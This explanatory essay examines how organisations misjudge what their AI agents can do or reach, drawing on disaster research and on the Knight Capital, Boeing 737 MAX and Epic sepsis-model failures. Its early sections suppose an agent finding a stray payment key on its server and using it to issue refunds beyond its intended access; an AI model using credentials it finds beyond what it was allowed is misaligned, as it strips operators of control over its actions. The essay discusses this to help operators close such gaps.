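# When operators do not know what their AI systems can do or reach: how ignorance inside organisations contributes to deployment failures

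## What an operator needs to know about an AI system, and how organisations fail to know it

Companies, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to write software, answer customers and sort through records. A system's *operator* is the organisation that runs it and can change or stop it. The term also covers the people in the organisation who do this work. Operators often have incomplete or mistaken knowledge of what their systems can do and reach. This ignorance has contributed to a number of deployment failures, meaning harm that follows from putting a system to use.

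The *developer*, which EU law calls the "provider", is the organisation that builds the model or system. A *deployer*, also a term from EU law, is an operator that uses a system in its own work, usually one that somebody else built. A developer that tests its own model is also an operator, and can be just as wrong about what the model can do or reach. Researchers have studied the same problem in power stations, aircraft and spacecraft for about fifty years, and much of what they found applies to AI.

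### How an agent acts

An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with little or no approval of each step. Its core is usually a language model, which by itself only produces text. A surrounding program gives the model a list of tools (search a database, run a command, send an email) and checks the model's output for requests to use them. The program carries out each request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next request, and the loop continues until the task ends or something stops it.

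Most of these tools connect to services that require a *credential*, which is a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it use the service. *Permissions* determine what the holder may do there, such as read, change or delete records. The service checks the credential and its permissions, but not the reason for the request. An agent with a key that allows deletion can therefore delete records, even if the engineer who issued the key two years ago did not have an AI agent in mind.

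An agent that can run commands on a computer can usually read files there as well. If one of those files contains an access key, the agent can use it to reach another service that nobody put on its list of tools.

### Capability, access and the written record

An operator can misjudge a system's *capability*, meaning what the system can do when given the means, or its *access*, meaning the tools, data and networks it can reach. The operator can also rely on a written record that describes either one wrongly. The main record is the *inventory*, which lists an organisation's AI systems with each one's owner, purpose and access. Permission lists and the developer's documentation are other such records. An operator can make one of these mistakes without making the others. For example, a firm may have tested a coding agent carefully and still not know that the machine it runs on holds a live key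 to the customer database.

An AI system's *intended access* is the set of tools, data and networks that the operator meant it to reach. Its *effective access* is everything it can actually reach, including through credentials and connections that it finds. The *access gap* is whatever the system can reach that the operator did not mean it to reach.

Suppose an online shop sets up an agent to answer customers' emails. The shop intends it to read the help pages and look up orders. But the agent runs on a server where an engineer once left a key to the payment service, and the cloud key for the order records also gives access to the backups.

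| Resource | Meant to reach | Can reach | Listed in the inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help pages | yes | yes | yes |
| Order records | yes | yes | yes |
| Payment service | no | yes | yes |
| Backups | no | yes | no |

Here, I contains two resources and E contains four, so the gap consists of the payment service and the backups. On paper, the shop's ignorance is smaller than the gap and covers only the backups, because somebody noticed the payment key and wrote it down. A finer table would also treat "read the orders" and "delete the orders" as separate resources, since a key may allow both when the operator has only the first in mind. At the company PocketOS, for example, a credential allowed more than engineers believed.

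An agent can also have less access than it needs. If it cannot reach the order records, its answers fail and somebody complains within the day. Surplus access produces no symptom until something uses it, so an operator learns little about it from ordinary operation. *Least privilege*, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task requires, is an attempt to prevent this surplus. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study that applies research on past disasters to AI, describes the same mismatch for behaviour in general: when people estimate a system's risks, they can easily assume a smaller set of behaviours than the real system can reach.

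Operators have to judge capability and access together. In the shop, a weak model might never open the file with the payment key, or might open it and not recognise the key. A stronger one, working on a customer's complaint about a refund, could recognise the key and use it. The same permission is therefore more dangerous with the stronger model. Effective access may also be wider, because it includes what the system finds, and a better model finds more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study of far larger harms that offers no measurements, argues that more capable AI does not simply mean more danger, because a system's effects also depend on which actions it may take, who uses it and which safeguards surround it.

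*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) uses Jacques Leplat's term "asynchronous evolution" for a change in one part of a system that is not matched by changes in the parts that depend on it. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from the Ariane 4 but kept the older rocket's inertial reference software, and its first launch failed. Engineers who analysed the hazards of early pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office while the device was programmed, but doctors later implanted the devices in children. The same problem arises when an operator reviews an AI agent's permissions, then replaces the underlying model without reviewing them again.

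### How organisations come to miss what matters

A firm full of competent people can leave a payment key on a server for years. The sociologist Barry Turner looked for the causes of disasters in the period before they happened. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) examined the public inquiries into three major disasters and found common features, including rigid institutional beliefs, "decoy" problems that distracted people from the real one, and neglect of complaints from outside. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Turner described an incubation period in which people miss or misread events that do not fit what the organisation believes. He concluded, in a passage quoted in the article *Barry Turner*, that because so many predisposing factors have built up, "the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant". If an AI agent deletes a database,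 the deletion is the last error, and Turner would have been more interested in earlier signs, such as unexplained log entries from months earlier.

Turner also asked why people fail to acquire and use available warnings. Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* relays the sociologist Andrew Hopkins's summary of the answer: the information may be completely unknown; people may note it without appreciating its significance; nobody may combine the separate pieces; bad news may not reach senior managers; or the organisation may have no category for the information. In the last case, for example, an engineer has nowhere to record the payment key if the inventory has a column for software licences but none for credentials.

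In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) distinguishes a "person approach", which traces accidents to the forgetfulness or inattention of individuals such as nurses and surgeons, from a "system approach". His central idea is the *latent condition*, a weakness that goes unnoticed in an organisation or system until other events turn it into an accident. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues set out the four levels at which Reason's theory places missing or broken barriers: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, supervision, and the influence of the organisation as a whole. Unsafe acts are active failures, and failures at the other three levels are latent. The usual picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, with an accident passing through where the holes line up. Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000), in *Man-made disasters*, combine this theory with Turner's account and describe latent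 errors that incubate.

The idea is useful in practice because a latent condition exists before the accident, so somebody can find and repair it. The shop could search its server for stray keys today. Kroll and colleagues object that the Swiss cheese model treats failures as random, when risk depends on how the system is put together. That seems right for access. The haste that leaves one key on a server probably also produces keys that grant too much access, so the two weaknesses are likely to occur together more often than chance would suggest.

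The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets failed. The presidential commission's account implied that managers at NASA, the US space agency, had knowingly taken a risk to launch on time. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts how she began with much the same belief and gave it up. Her sources, which included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, showed her that actions the commission had mistaken for violations had followed NASA's own rules.

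Part of her explanation is *structural secrecy*, in which an organisation's structure can keep the seriousness of a problem from the people who could intervene, even when nobody is hiding anything. NASA reviewed risks before each launch in four tiers. At the lowest tier, engineers brought thick packages of charts and argued for a day. By the top tier, the presentation was down to two pages and ten minutes, and it no longer included the contradictory data. External safety regulators inspected infrequently and heard of a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious.

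Accurate paperwork helped less than one might expect. In 1985 an engineer, Roger Boisjoly, warned in a memo of "catastrophe". But the word was an official category in NASA's tracking system, and over 700 shuttle parts had the same classification as the boosters. His colleagues therefore did not read the memo as a strong warning. An inventory that marks every AI agent "high risk" would make serious warnings similarly hard to recognise.

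*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) attributes structural secrecy to division of labour and hierarchical reporting. They argue that leading AI laboratories are prone to it because safety teams, product teams and leadership work with different information and under different incentives. Their evidence is much thinner than Vaughan's. It relies on the public departures of safety researchers and on historical parallels, whereas the commission could compel NASA to hand over its documents.

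Leveson, an engineer, treats safety as a control problem. A controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to observe its state, and a *process model*, which represents the system's state and possible behaviour. In her account, accidents most often happen when the process model does not match the system, especially those in which every component works and the problem is how they interact. A person who supervises automation needs a model of the process and a model of the automation. The operator of an agent therefore needs a model of the services and data the agent acts on, and a model of the agent itself.

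An operator's picture of a system may be wrong from the start, or become wrong later because feedback is missing, false or late. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control room indicator showed whether power had reached a valve, but staff took it to show that the valve had moved. Operators can make the same mistake with an AI agent's settings page, which shows the permissions somebody granted. These may differ from what the agent can actually reach, which somebody has to test.

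Leveson also points to boundaries between groups. A Milstar satellite never reached its proper orbit because the launcher's software used erroneous data from a load tape. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, because everyone assumed someone else was doing it. An AI agent may have several such boundaries, with its model coming from a developer, its tools from a software vendor and its keys from the IT department. Leveson writes that manufacturers must tell customers which assumptions about use underlie the safety analysis. The usual example of a failure to do this is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots did not hear about important differences in one of its subsystems.

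### Whether complex systems can be known at all

These explanations suggest that better-informed people could have prevented the accident. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who wrote in the aftermath of Three Mile Island, denied this for one class of system. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) sets out his argument. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that people cannot see or quickly understand. It is *tightly coupled* if a change in one part rapidly affects many others. In a system with both properties, small independent failures combine unpredictably and spread before the staff understand them, causing what Perrow called "normal" accidents.

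Extra safety devices do not solve the problem, because they also add complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems where an accident would be extremely serious.

The reply came from research on "high-reliability organisations", which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few accidents. Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and others studied two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, firefighting teams and the management of electricity grids. They credited the low number of accidents to leaders who put safety and performance first, a culture of reliability, systematic learning from near misses, and redundancy.

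Dulac and colleagues think the reply does not answer Perrow's argument. The researchers themselves say that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", whereas Perrow's argument concerns systems about which nobody can know that much. Air traffic control is also loosely coupled by design, with separate sectors and ample distance between aircraft. But Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow is too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy. Designers can also remove a hazard or decouple the parts, and some protection requires no foresight about causes. A ship can carry lifeboats, for example, even if nobody has predicted every way it might sink. Leveson, a co-author, is promoting her own approach, so the paper is not a neutral verdict on the dispute, but the point about lifeboats holds regardless.

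An agent with wide access to a company's network looks like one of Perrow's systems. It can combine tools in an order that nobody planned, and it can finish before anyone has read its log. But his objection seems to apply more to capability than to access. No operator will ever list everything a capable model might do, but only a limited number of services accept a particular key, and an engineer can test them. Once the shop takes the payment key off the server, it no longer has to predict what the agent would do with that key. Least privilege is in this sense a form of decoupling, and it reduces how much an operator has to know. However, tightly coupled designs exist largely because they do more, and an agent that can reach very little is often not much use.

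### Who knew, and what they knew

After an incident, saying that an organisation "did not know" can mean quite different things. Sometimes nobody knew, as with the error in the Milstar tape, which one test would have revealed. Other facts may be impossible to discover with any test available at the time, such as an ability of a new model that no evaluator has thought to look for.

Sometimes one person in an organisation knows something that the person making a decision does not. In 1998 controllers lost contact with the solar observatory SOHO. According to Leveson, one factor was that nobody had told them about a functional change in a procedure for spinning down the spacecraft's gyroscopes. They needed somebody to pass on what the organisation already knew, and more testing would have done little to help them.

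Sometimes the people in charge have the information and do not act on it. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test and found that the bank's bond portfolio was vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and a run on its assets followed. The bank lacked a commitment to act on the finding. Kroll and colleagues also argue that in safety cultures generally, permission to raise a concern does little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, lists denial and structural impediment among the information difficulties that filter out warnings, and the bank and the solar observatory illustrate them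 fairly well.

In the online shop, nobody knew about the backups. The payment key is harder to classify because it was listed in the inventory. If the manager who approved the agent never opened the inventory, the knowledge did not reach her. If she read the entry and approved the agent anyway, she knew and did not act.

The Challenger disaster shows why accounts of a failure need to specify exactly what people knew. Kroll and colleagues count it among the disasters whose risks were well known beforehand but not acted on. Vaughan agrees that everyone knew about the recurring O-ring damage, but she found that managers and engineers had together come to regard it, wrongly, as an acceptable risk. The night before the launch was different, because the contractor's engineers objected to launching in the forecast cold and NASA's managers went ahead. One accident can therefore involve more than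 one kind of ignorance.

A claim about what an organisation knew also needs to specify when it knew it, because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable after it has happened than before. Vaughan describes how the O-ring damage appeared to insiders at the time. The signals were mixed, because flights without damage followed a repair. Some were weak, because the damage had a cause that seemed unlikely to recur, and once damage became frequent, it became routine. There were also many competing signals. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any time for just over 4,000 critical components, each waiver allowing flight with a problem not fully resolved. Staff saw the waiver that mattered among thousands of others, without an accident report to single it out.

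Case studies are also biased, because organisations that leave keys on servers and suffer no harm seldom publish a report about it. Barkett and colleagues, who chose their three disasters for the quality of the records, concede that the cases establish how the dynamics operate but not how often they end in failure. Even so, an operator that skipped a check that was easy and customary at the time cannot dismiss criticism as hindsight.

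Whether knowledge would have prevented the harm depends on what people would have done with it. Leveson argues that at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, where a gas leak in 1984 led to the worst industrial accident in history, years of cost-cutting had left so little margin for error that a different slip would eventually have caused a disaster if this one had not. A similar leak had occurred the year before. In the shop, a manager who learns of the payment key could revoke it, or she could instruct the agent not to issue refunds, which would address only one use of the key.

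## Knight Capital and the Boeing 737 MAX: two accidents with unknown software functions

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 when its software ran a function that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after a flight-control function that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual repeatedly pushed their noses down. Neither system was an AI agent, but both acted quickly and without anyone's approval, and the people running them did not know what the software could do. Knight maintained its own software and could have inspected it at any time in those nine years, while airlines and pilots had to rely on Boeing to tell them about the flight-control function.

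### A disused function at Knight Capital

Knight, based in New Jersey, traded shares for its customers and for itself, and accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US markets, investigated the accident and published its findings in an enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so the findings were never tested in a contested hearing. The SEC had to show that Knight had broken a rule on risk controls, so its account concentrates on the missing controls.

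The losses came from an order router called SMARS. It received customers' orders ("parent" orders) from Knight's other systems, and for each one sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues. SMARS had once included a function called Power Peg. A counter tracked how many shares of the parent order Knight had traded, and Power Peg stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete.

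Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code to use it for something else, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. The move created a latent condition that lasted seven years, in which Power Peg would keep sending child orders without limit if anything activated it.

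Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, but Knight reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had switched Power Peg on. A server with the new code would respond to the flag by running the new function, but a server that still had the old code would run Power Peg, so every server needed the update.

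Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive that information.

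In about 45 minutes, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with unintended holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of trading. Other investors were also affected. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than ten percent while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

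### What Knight's staff could have noticed

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". A programmer who remembered Power Peg would probably have wondered why an error message mentioned it nine years after the firm had stopped using it. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and according to the SEC the people who received them generally did not review them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened either.

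Senior staff noticed that something was wrong when trading began. Large positions were building up in an account that held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the large ones were coming from.

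The technology team then had to look for the fault while SMARS kept trading, with no procedure for when to disconnect it. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so orders activated Power Peg on those servers as well. The team presumably suspected the code that had changed most recently, which is usually a sensible guess. Their process model, or picture of what the system was doing, was wrong, and acting on it increased the losses.

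The SEC names three checks that could have prevented the accident or revealed the fault beforehand. Knight could have required a second person to check the installation, included the emails in its monitoring, or retested Power Peg in 2005. The installation check is the most convincing, since it would have taken little effort and the missing code was easy to find. Monitoring the emails is a less certain remedy, because staff would have had about 90 minutes to notice, understand and repair the error, and the later removal of the good code suggests that a hurried repair might have gone wrong. A retest in 2005 would probably have revealed the missing counter, but Knight might have decided that a fault in unused code did not matter.

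Knight could also have limited the damage without knowing anything about Power Peg. It could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those coming in, or blocked new orders automatically once the firm's total exposure passed a set amount. One of its trading groups already automatically shut down some of its strategies when they exceeded their limits. Such controls work whatever the cause of the fault. Better knowledge would probably have prevented the accident, but Knight also lost as much as it did because it had so few controls on the orders its router sent to the market.

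The firm's written records did not help either. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, required Knight to keep a written description of its risk controls. The compliance department's first list was incomplete. A longer description in September 2011 omitted a trading group that produced much of Knight's business, and the firm did not add another important trading desk until July 2012, about a year after the deadline. Staff had to spend considerable time correcting the document before they could review anything.

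Even a complete document might not have led reviewers to remove Power Peg, because they checked whether existing controls worked and did not consider whether SMARS itself could malfunction or whether unused code remained on the servers. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but believed that the certificate covered actual compliance. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements, and they too believed that Knight complied.

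Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011, when one trading desk mistakenly kept using test data on the Monday morning after a weekend disaster recovery test and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, though the accident had given it a reason to. After the August 2012 accident, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

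### What MCAS did, and how it grew

Boeing developed the 737 MAX as a new version of an airliner first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, which in some conditions tended to push the nose further up when it was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how MCAS worked.

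A sensor on each side of the aircraft measures the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing loses lift. MCAS switched on when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the angle exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. It then moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. Once the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.

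Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with the stabiliser trim switches on their control wheels. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The measured angle would fall and end the cycle if the sensor was working, but a sensor stuck on a false high reading would keep the cycle going for as long as the conditions for MCAS remained.

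Boeing first designed MCAS for relatively fast flight and later extended it to low speeds. The most detailed account of how this happened is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and some of its language is accusatory, but it cites internal Boeing emails and interviews with the managers involved.

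In March 2016 the head of the 737 MAX programme, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a redesign that increased MCAS's power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash, so they approved the change believing that MCAS was weaker than it was. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with its request to the FAA.

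Boeing also let MCAS act on the reading of only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. In 2015 a Boeing employee had asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures", but Boeing delivered the aircraft with that vulnerability. Teal told the House committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, or that it could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. Teal had an obvious interest in saying this, but his claim is at least plausible given how Boeing divided up the work.

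The two investigations differ on what Boeing did after the redesign. According to the House committee, Boeing failed to re-evaluate the system or analyse the effects of single and multiple failures. The NTSB reports that Boeing reassessed the hazard by having pilots fly the scenario in a motion simulator, and concluded that its classification should stay the same. Both accounts can be true if Boeing tested what a runaway MCAS would feel like but did not analyse what might cause it.

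### What Boeing knew and did not pass on

Boeing had evidence that pilots might react too slowly. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause in a flight simulator, and found the condition "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed pilots would react within four seconds. The result came from one pilot in one test, but Boeing included it in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

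At least four of the people who knew about the result were *authorized representatives*, Boeing employees with permission to check compliance on the FAA's behalf. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. It also acknowledged that Boeing had no legal duty to share the result with the FAA or its own customers.

Boeing had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have had to cut at least $1 million from the price of each aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders, with an option on 191 more. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. They noted in their minutes that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there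 may be a greater certification and training impact".

Engineers came close to foreseeing the 737 MAX crashes. During a test flight in June 2016, MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft, and an authorized representative raised concerns that included false sensor readings. Boeing colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted these concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that it was not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the aircraft badly out of trim, which is more or less what happened in the first crash.

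Barkett and colleagues attribute the crashes to a gradual drift in which each change to MCAS was judged acceptable and the FAA's long-standing trust in Boeing replaced independent checking. They argue that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that commercial pressure overrode their concerns. This explanation fits the 2013 minutes and the 2016 emails better than simple ignorance does. But it treats Boeing's engineers as if they all knew the same things. One person had asked about the sensor, others knew about the slow reaction, and others had seen the repeated activation. If Teal's testimony is accurate, the person who approved the redesign knew none of this, even though others at Boeing did.

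The operators' manual was also wrong about another 737 MAX feature, the AOA Disagree alert, which was supposed to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing tested the software in July 2015 without detecting the error. It discovered the problem in August 2017, postponed the correction until 2020, and prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it.

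A year after that discovery, Boeing gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a manual that explained how the alert was meant to work, with no indication that it was inoperative. Pilots who read the manual carefully would have taken the absence of an alert to mean that their sensors agreed. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, and it was only one of several possible clues to a faulty sensor. Still, this entry gave pilots false information, rather than leaving information out as the omission of MCAS did.

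### Boeing's assumptions about pilots

Safety analysts rate a fault as less dangerous if they expect pilots to correct it quickly. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". The NTSB examined the assumptions behind that classification. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow a memorised procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", which includes switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and trimming the aircraft by hand.

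These assumptions matched FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. Boeing also tested pilots' response in a simulator. Engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it, and the pilots noticed the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping and the column becoming heavier. The test was unrealistic, however, because the engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor as the cause of the movement.

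On a real flight, the faulty sensor that activated MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift, and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Pilots therefore had to sort through several apparently separate problems before they could identify the one that mattered. Boeing had tested whether pilots could solve that problem when presented with it, but not whether they could find it among the others. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses.

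The NTSB compared this with the loss of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic in 2009, when the crew could not quickly diagnose blocked airspeed probes from a succession of failure messages. Most modern airliners have a central display that helps pilots decide which fault to deal with first. Boeing obtained an exemption for the 737 MAX on grounds of cost and practicality. The House committee thought such a display might have reduced the pilots' confusion.

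### The first crash

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor read about 20 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down several times and the pilots corrected it each time. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told them to use the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor. The captain did so. When he switched the power back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again. The crew flew the rest of the way with manual trim and landed safely.

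After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings, but did not mention the runaway stabiliser or the cutout switches. The aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as flight 610 with the same sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The crew countered it with their trim switches, but no longer fully towards the end. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

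Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, found nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) summarises them as design flaws, inadequate training and poor maintenance. The investigators found that the flight manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS", as quoted in the Phnom Penh Post. They also criticised the reliance on one sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). A summary of the KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) adds that nobody corrected the fault after the previous flight because the entry about it was incomplete.

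The crew of flight 610 therefore lacked both Boeing's knowledge of MCAS and the previous crew's knowledge of how to stop it. Ignorance of MCAS made the crash much more likely but not inevitable, since the previous crew's survival shows that pilots could deal with MCAS without having heard of it. They needed to recognise that the stabiliser was running away, which a third person with no flying to do was well placed to notice.

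The captain of flight 610 had flown more than 5,100 hours on various 737s and the first officer more than 4,200, so inexperience is not a good alternative explanation for the crash.

### The second crash, after the warning

Ignorance was only part of the problem. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash of Lion Air flight 610, the FAA issued an emergency directive that revised the 737 MAX flight manual. According to the NTSB, the revision explained that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down movements and increasing force on the controls. It told pilots to carry out the runaway stabiliser procedure, set the cutout switches, and leave them set for the rest of the flight. The directive thus connected the symptoms to the remedy, which the crew of flight 610 had not done.

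Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. Its left angle-of-attack sensor soon read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The stick shaker started, and after the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain partly corrected this with his trim switches. When MCAS activated again, he fully countered that movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first activation.

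The pilots then discussed the cutout switches, and the flight recorder's data indicate that they used them. This stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and the crew had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, someone briefly used the electric trim twice. The stabiliser moved, which suggests that the crew had switched its power back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

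| Flight | Information available to pilots | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | No mention of MCAS | Cut the power to the stabiliser and trimmed by hand, with a third pilot's help | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | No mention of MCAS, and no record of the previous crew's solution | Countered more than 20 movements with the trim switches | 189 people killed |
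| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | FAA directive describing the symptoms and the procedure | Cut the power, then apparently restored it | 157 people killed |

The Ethiopian crew knew about the switches and used them, so the crash is difficult to explain by ignorance alone. They later turned the power back on, although the instruction was to leave it off, but they may have known this and found that they could not keep the aircraft level without electric trim. The NTSB does not say why they turned the power back on, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said when it published its recommendations that it did not analyse the pilots' actions.

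Written information about a failure also does not give pilots practice in handling it while the control column shakes and several alarms sound. The captain had reportedly not trained in his airline's 737 MAX simulator. The NTSB considered that the crews in both accidents lacked the tools to identify the most effective response, even though one of the flights took place after the directive.

The directive shows that the FAA, which had the power to ground the aircraft, also knew by 7 November what a false sensor reading could do to it. The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to keep flying and relied on pilots to manage the failure. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. Ignorance of the failure does not explain those four months of delay, though the FAA may still have misjudged how well pilots would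 cope.

The accidents would have been easier to prevent in 2016, before airlines had received any of the aircraft. If the FAA officials who approved the change to the manual had known about the stronger MCAS, its single sensor and the ten-second test, they could have demanded a different design. They might not have done so, since the House committee also describes FAA managers who overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. But the officials would have had months to act and the authority to require a change, while the pilots had only minutes and had to work around the existing design.

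An engineer at Knight Capital who learned that Power Peg was still on the eighth server could have deleted it before the market opened, but a 737 MAX pilot who learned about MCAS still had to fly with it.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing developed a new version of MCAS, which regulators had not yet certified when Indonesian investigators published their final report a year later. Responding to the report, Boeing said MCAS would now activate only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading, and that pilots would always be able to override it with the control column. Boeing said these changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever recurring. It was also updating its manuals and training, but the new limits on MCAS would apply even if a pilot had forgotten the manual.

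## The Epic sepsis model: a hospital tool that performed worse than its users were told

Hospitals that used the Epic sepsis model knew what it was for and had accuracy figures from its developer. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the model was much less accurate on their own hospital's patients than those figures suggested. The developer released a revised model in 2022, which has done considerably better in tests.

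The model produced a score that could trigger a warning, and doctors and nurses decided how to respond, so the hospitals' mistake was about the model's capability, not its access. The sepsis model did what its users expected, but less well, whereas Power Peg and MCAS did things that surprised people.

### A warning inside the records software

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that causes organs to begin failing. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's statement about the 2021 study, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is often hard to recognise as it develops.

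Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, which 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. The sepsis model came as part of that software, so a hospital could use it without buying a separate product. According to a news report republished by the AI Incident Database, Epic said 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model.

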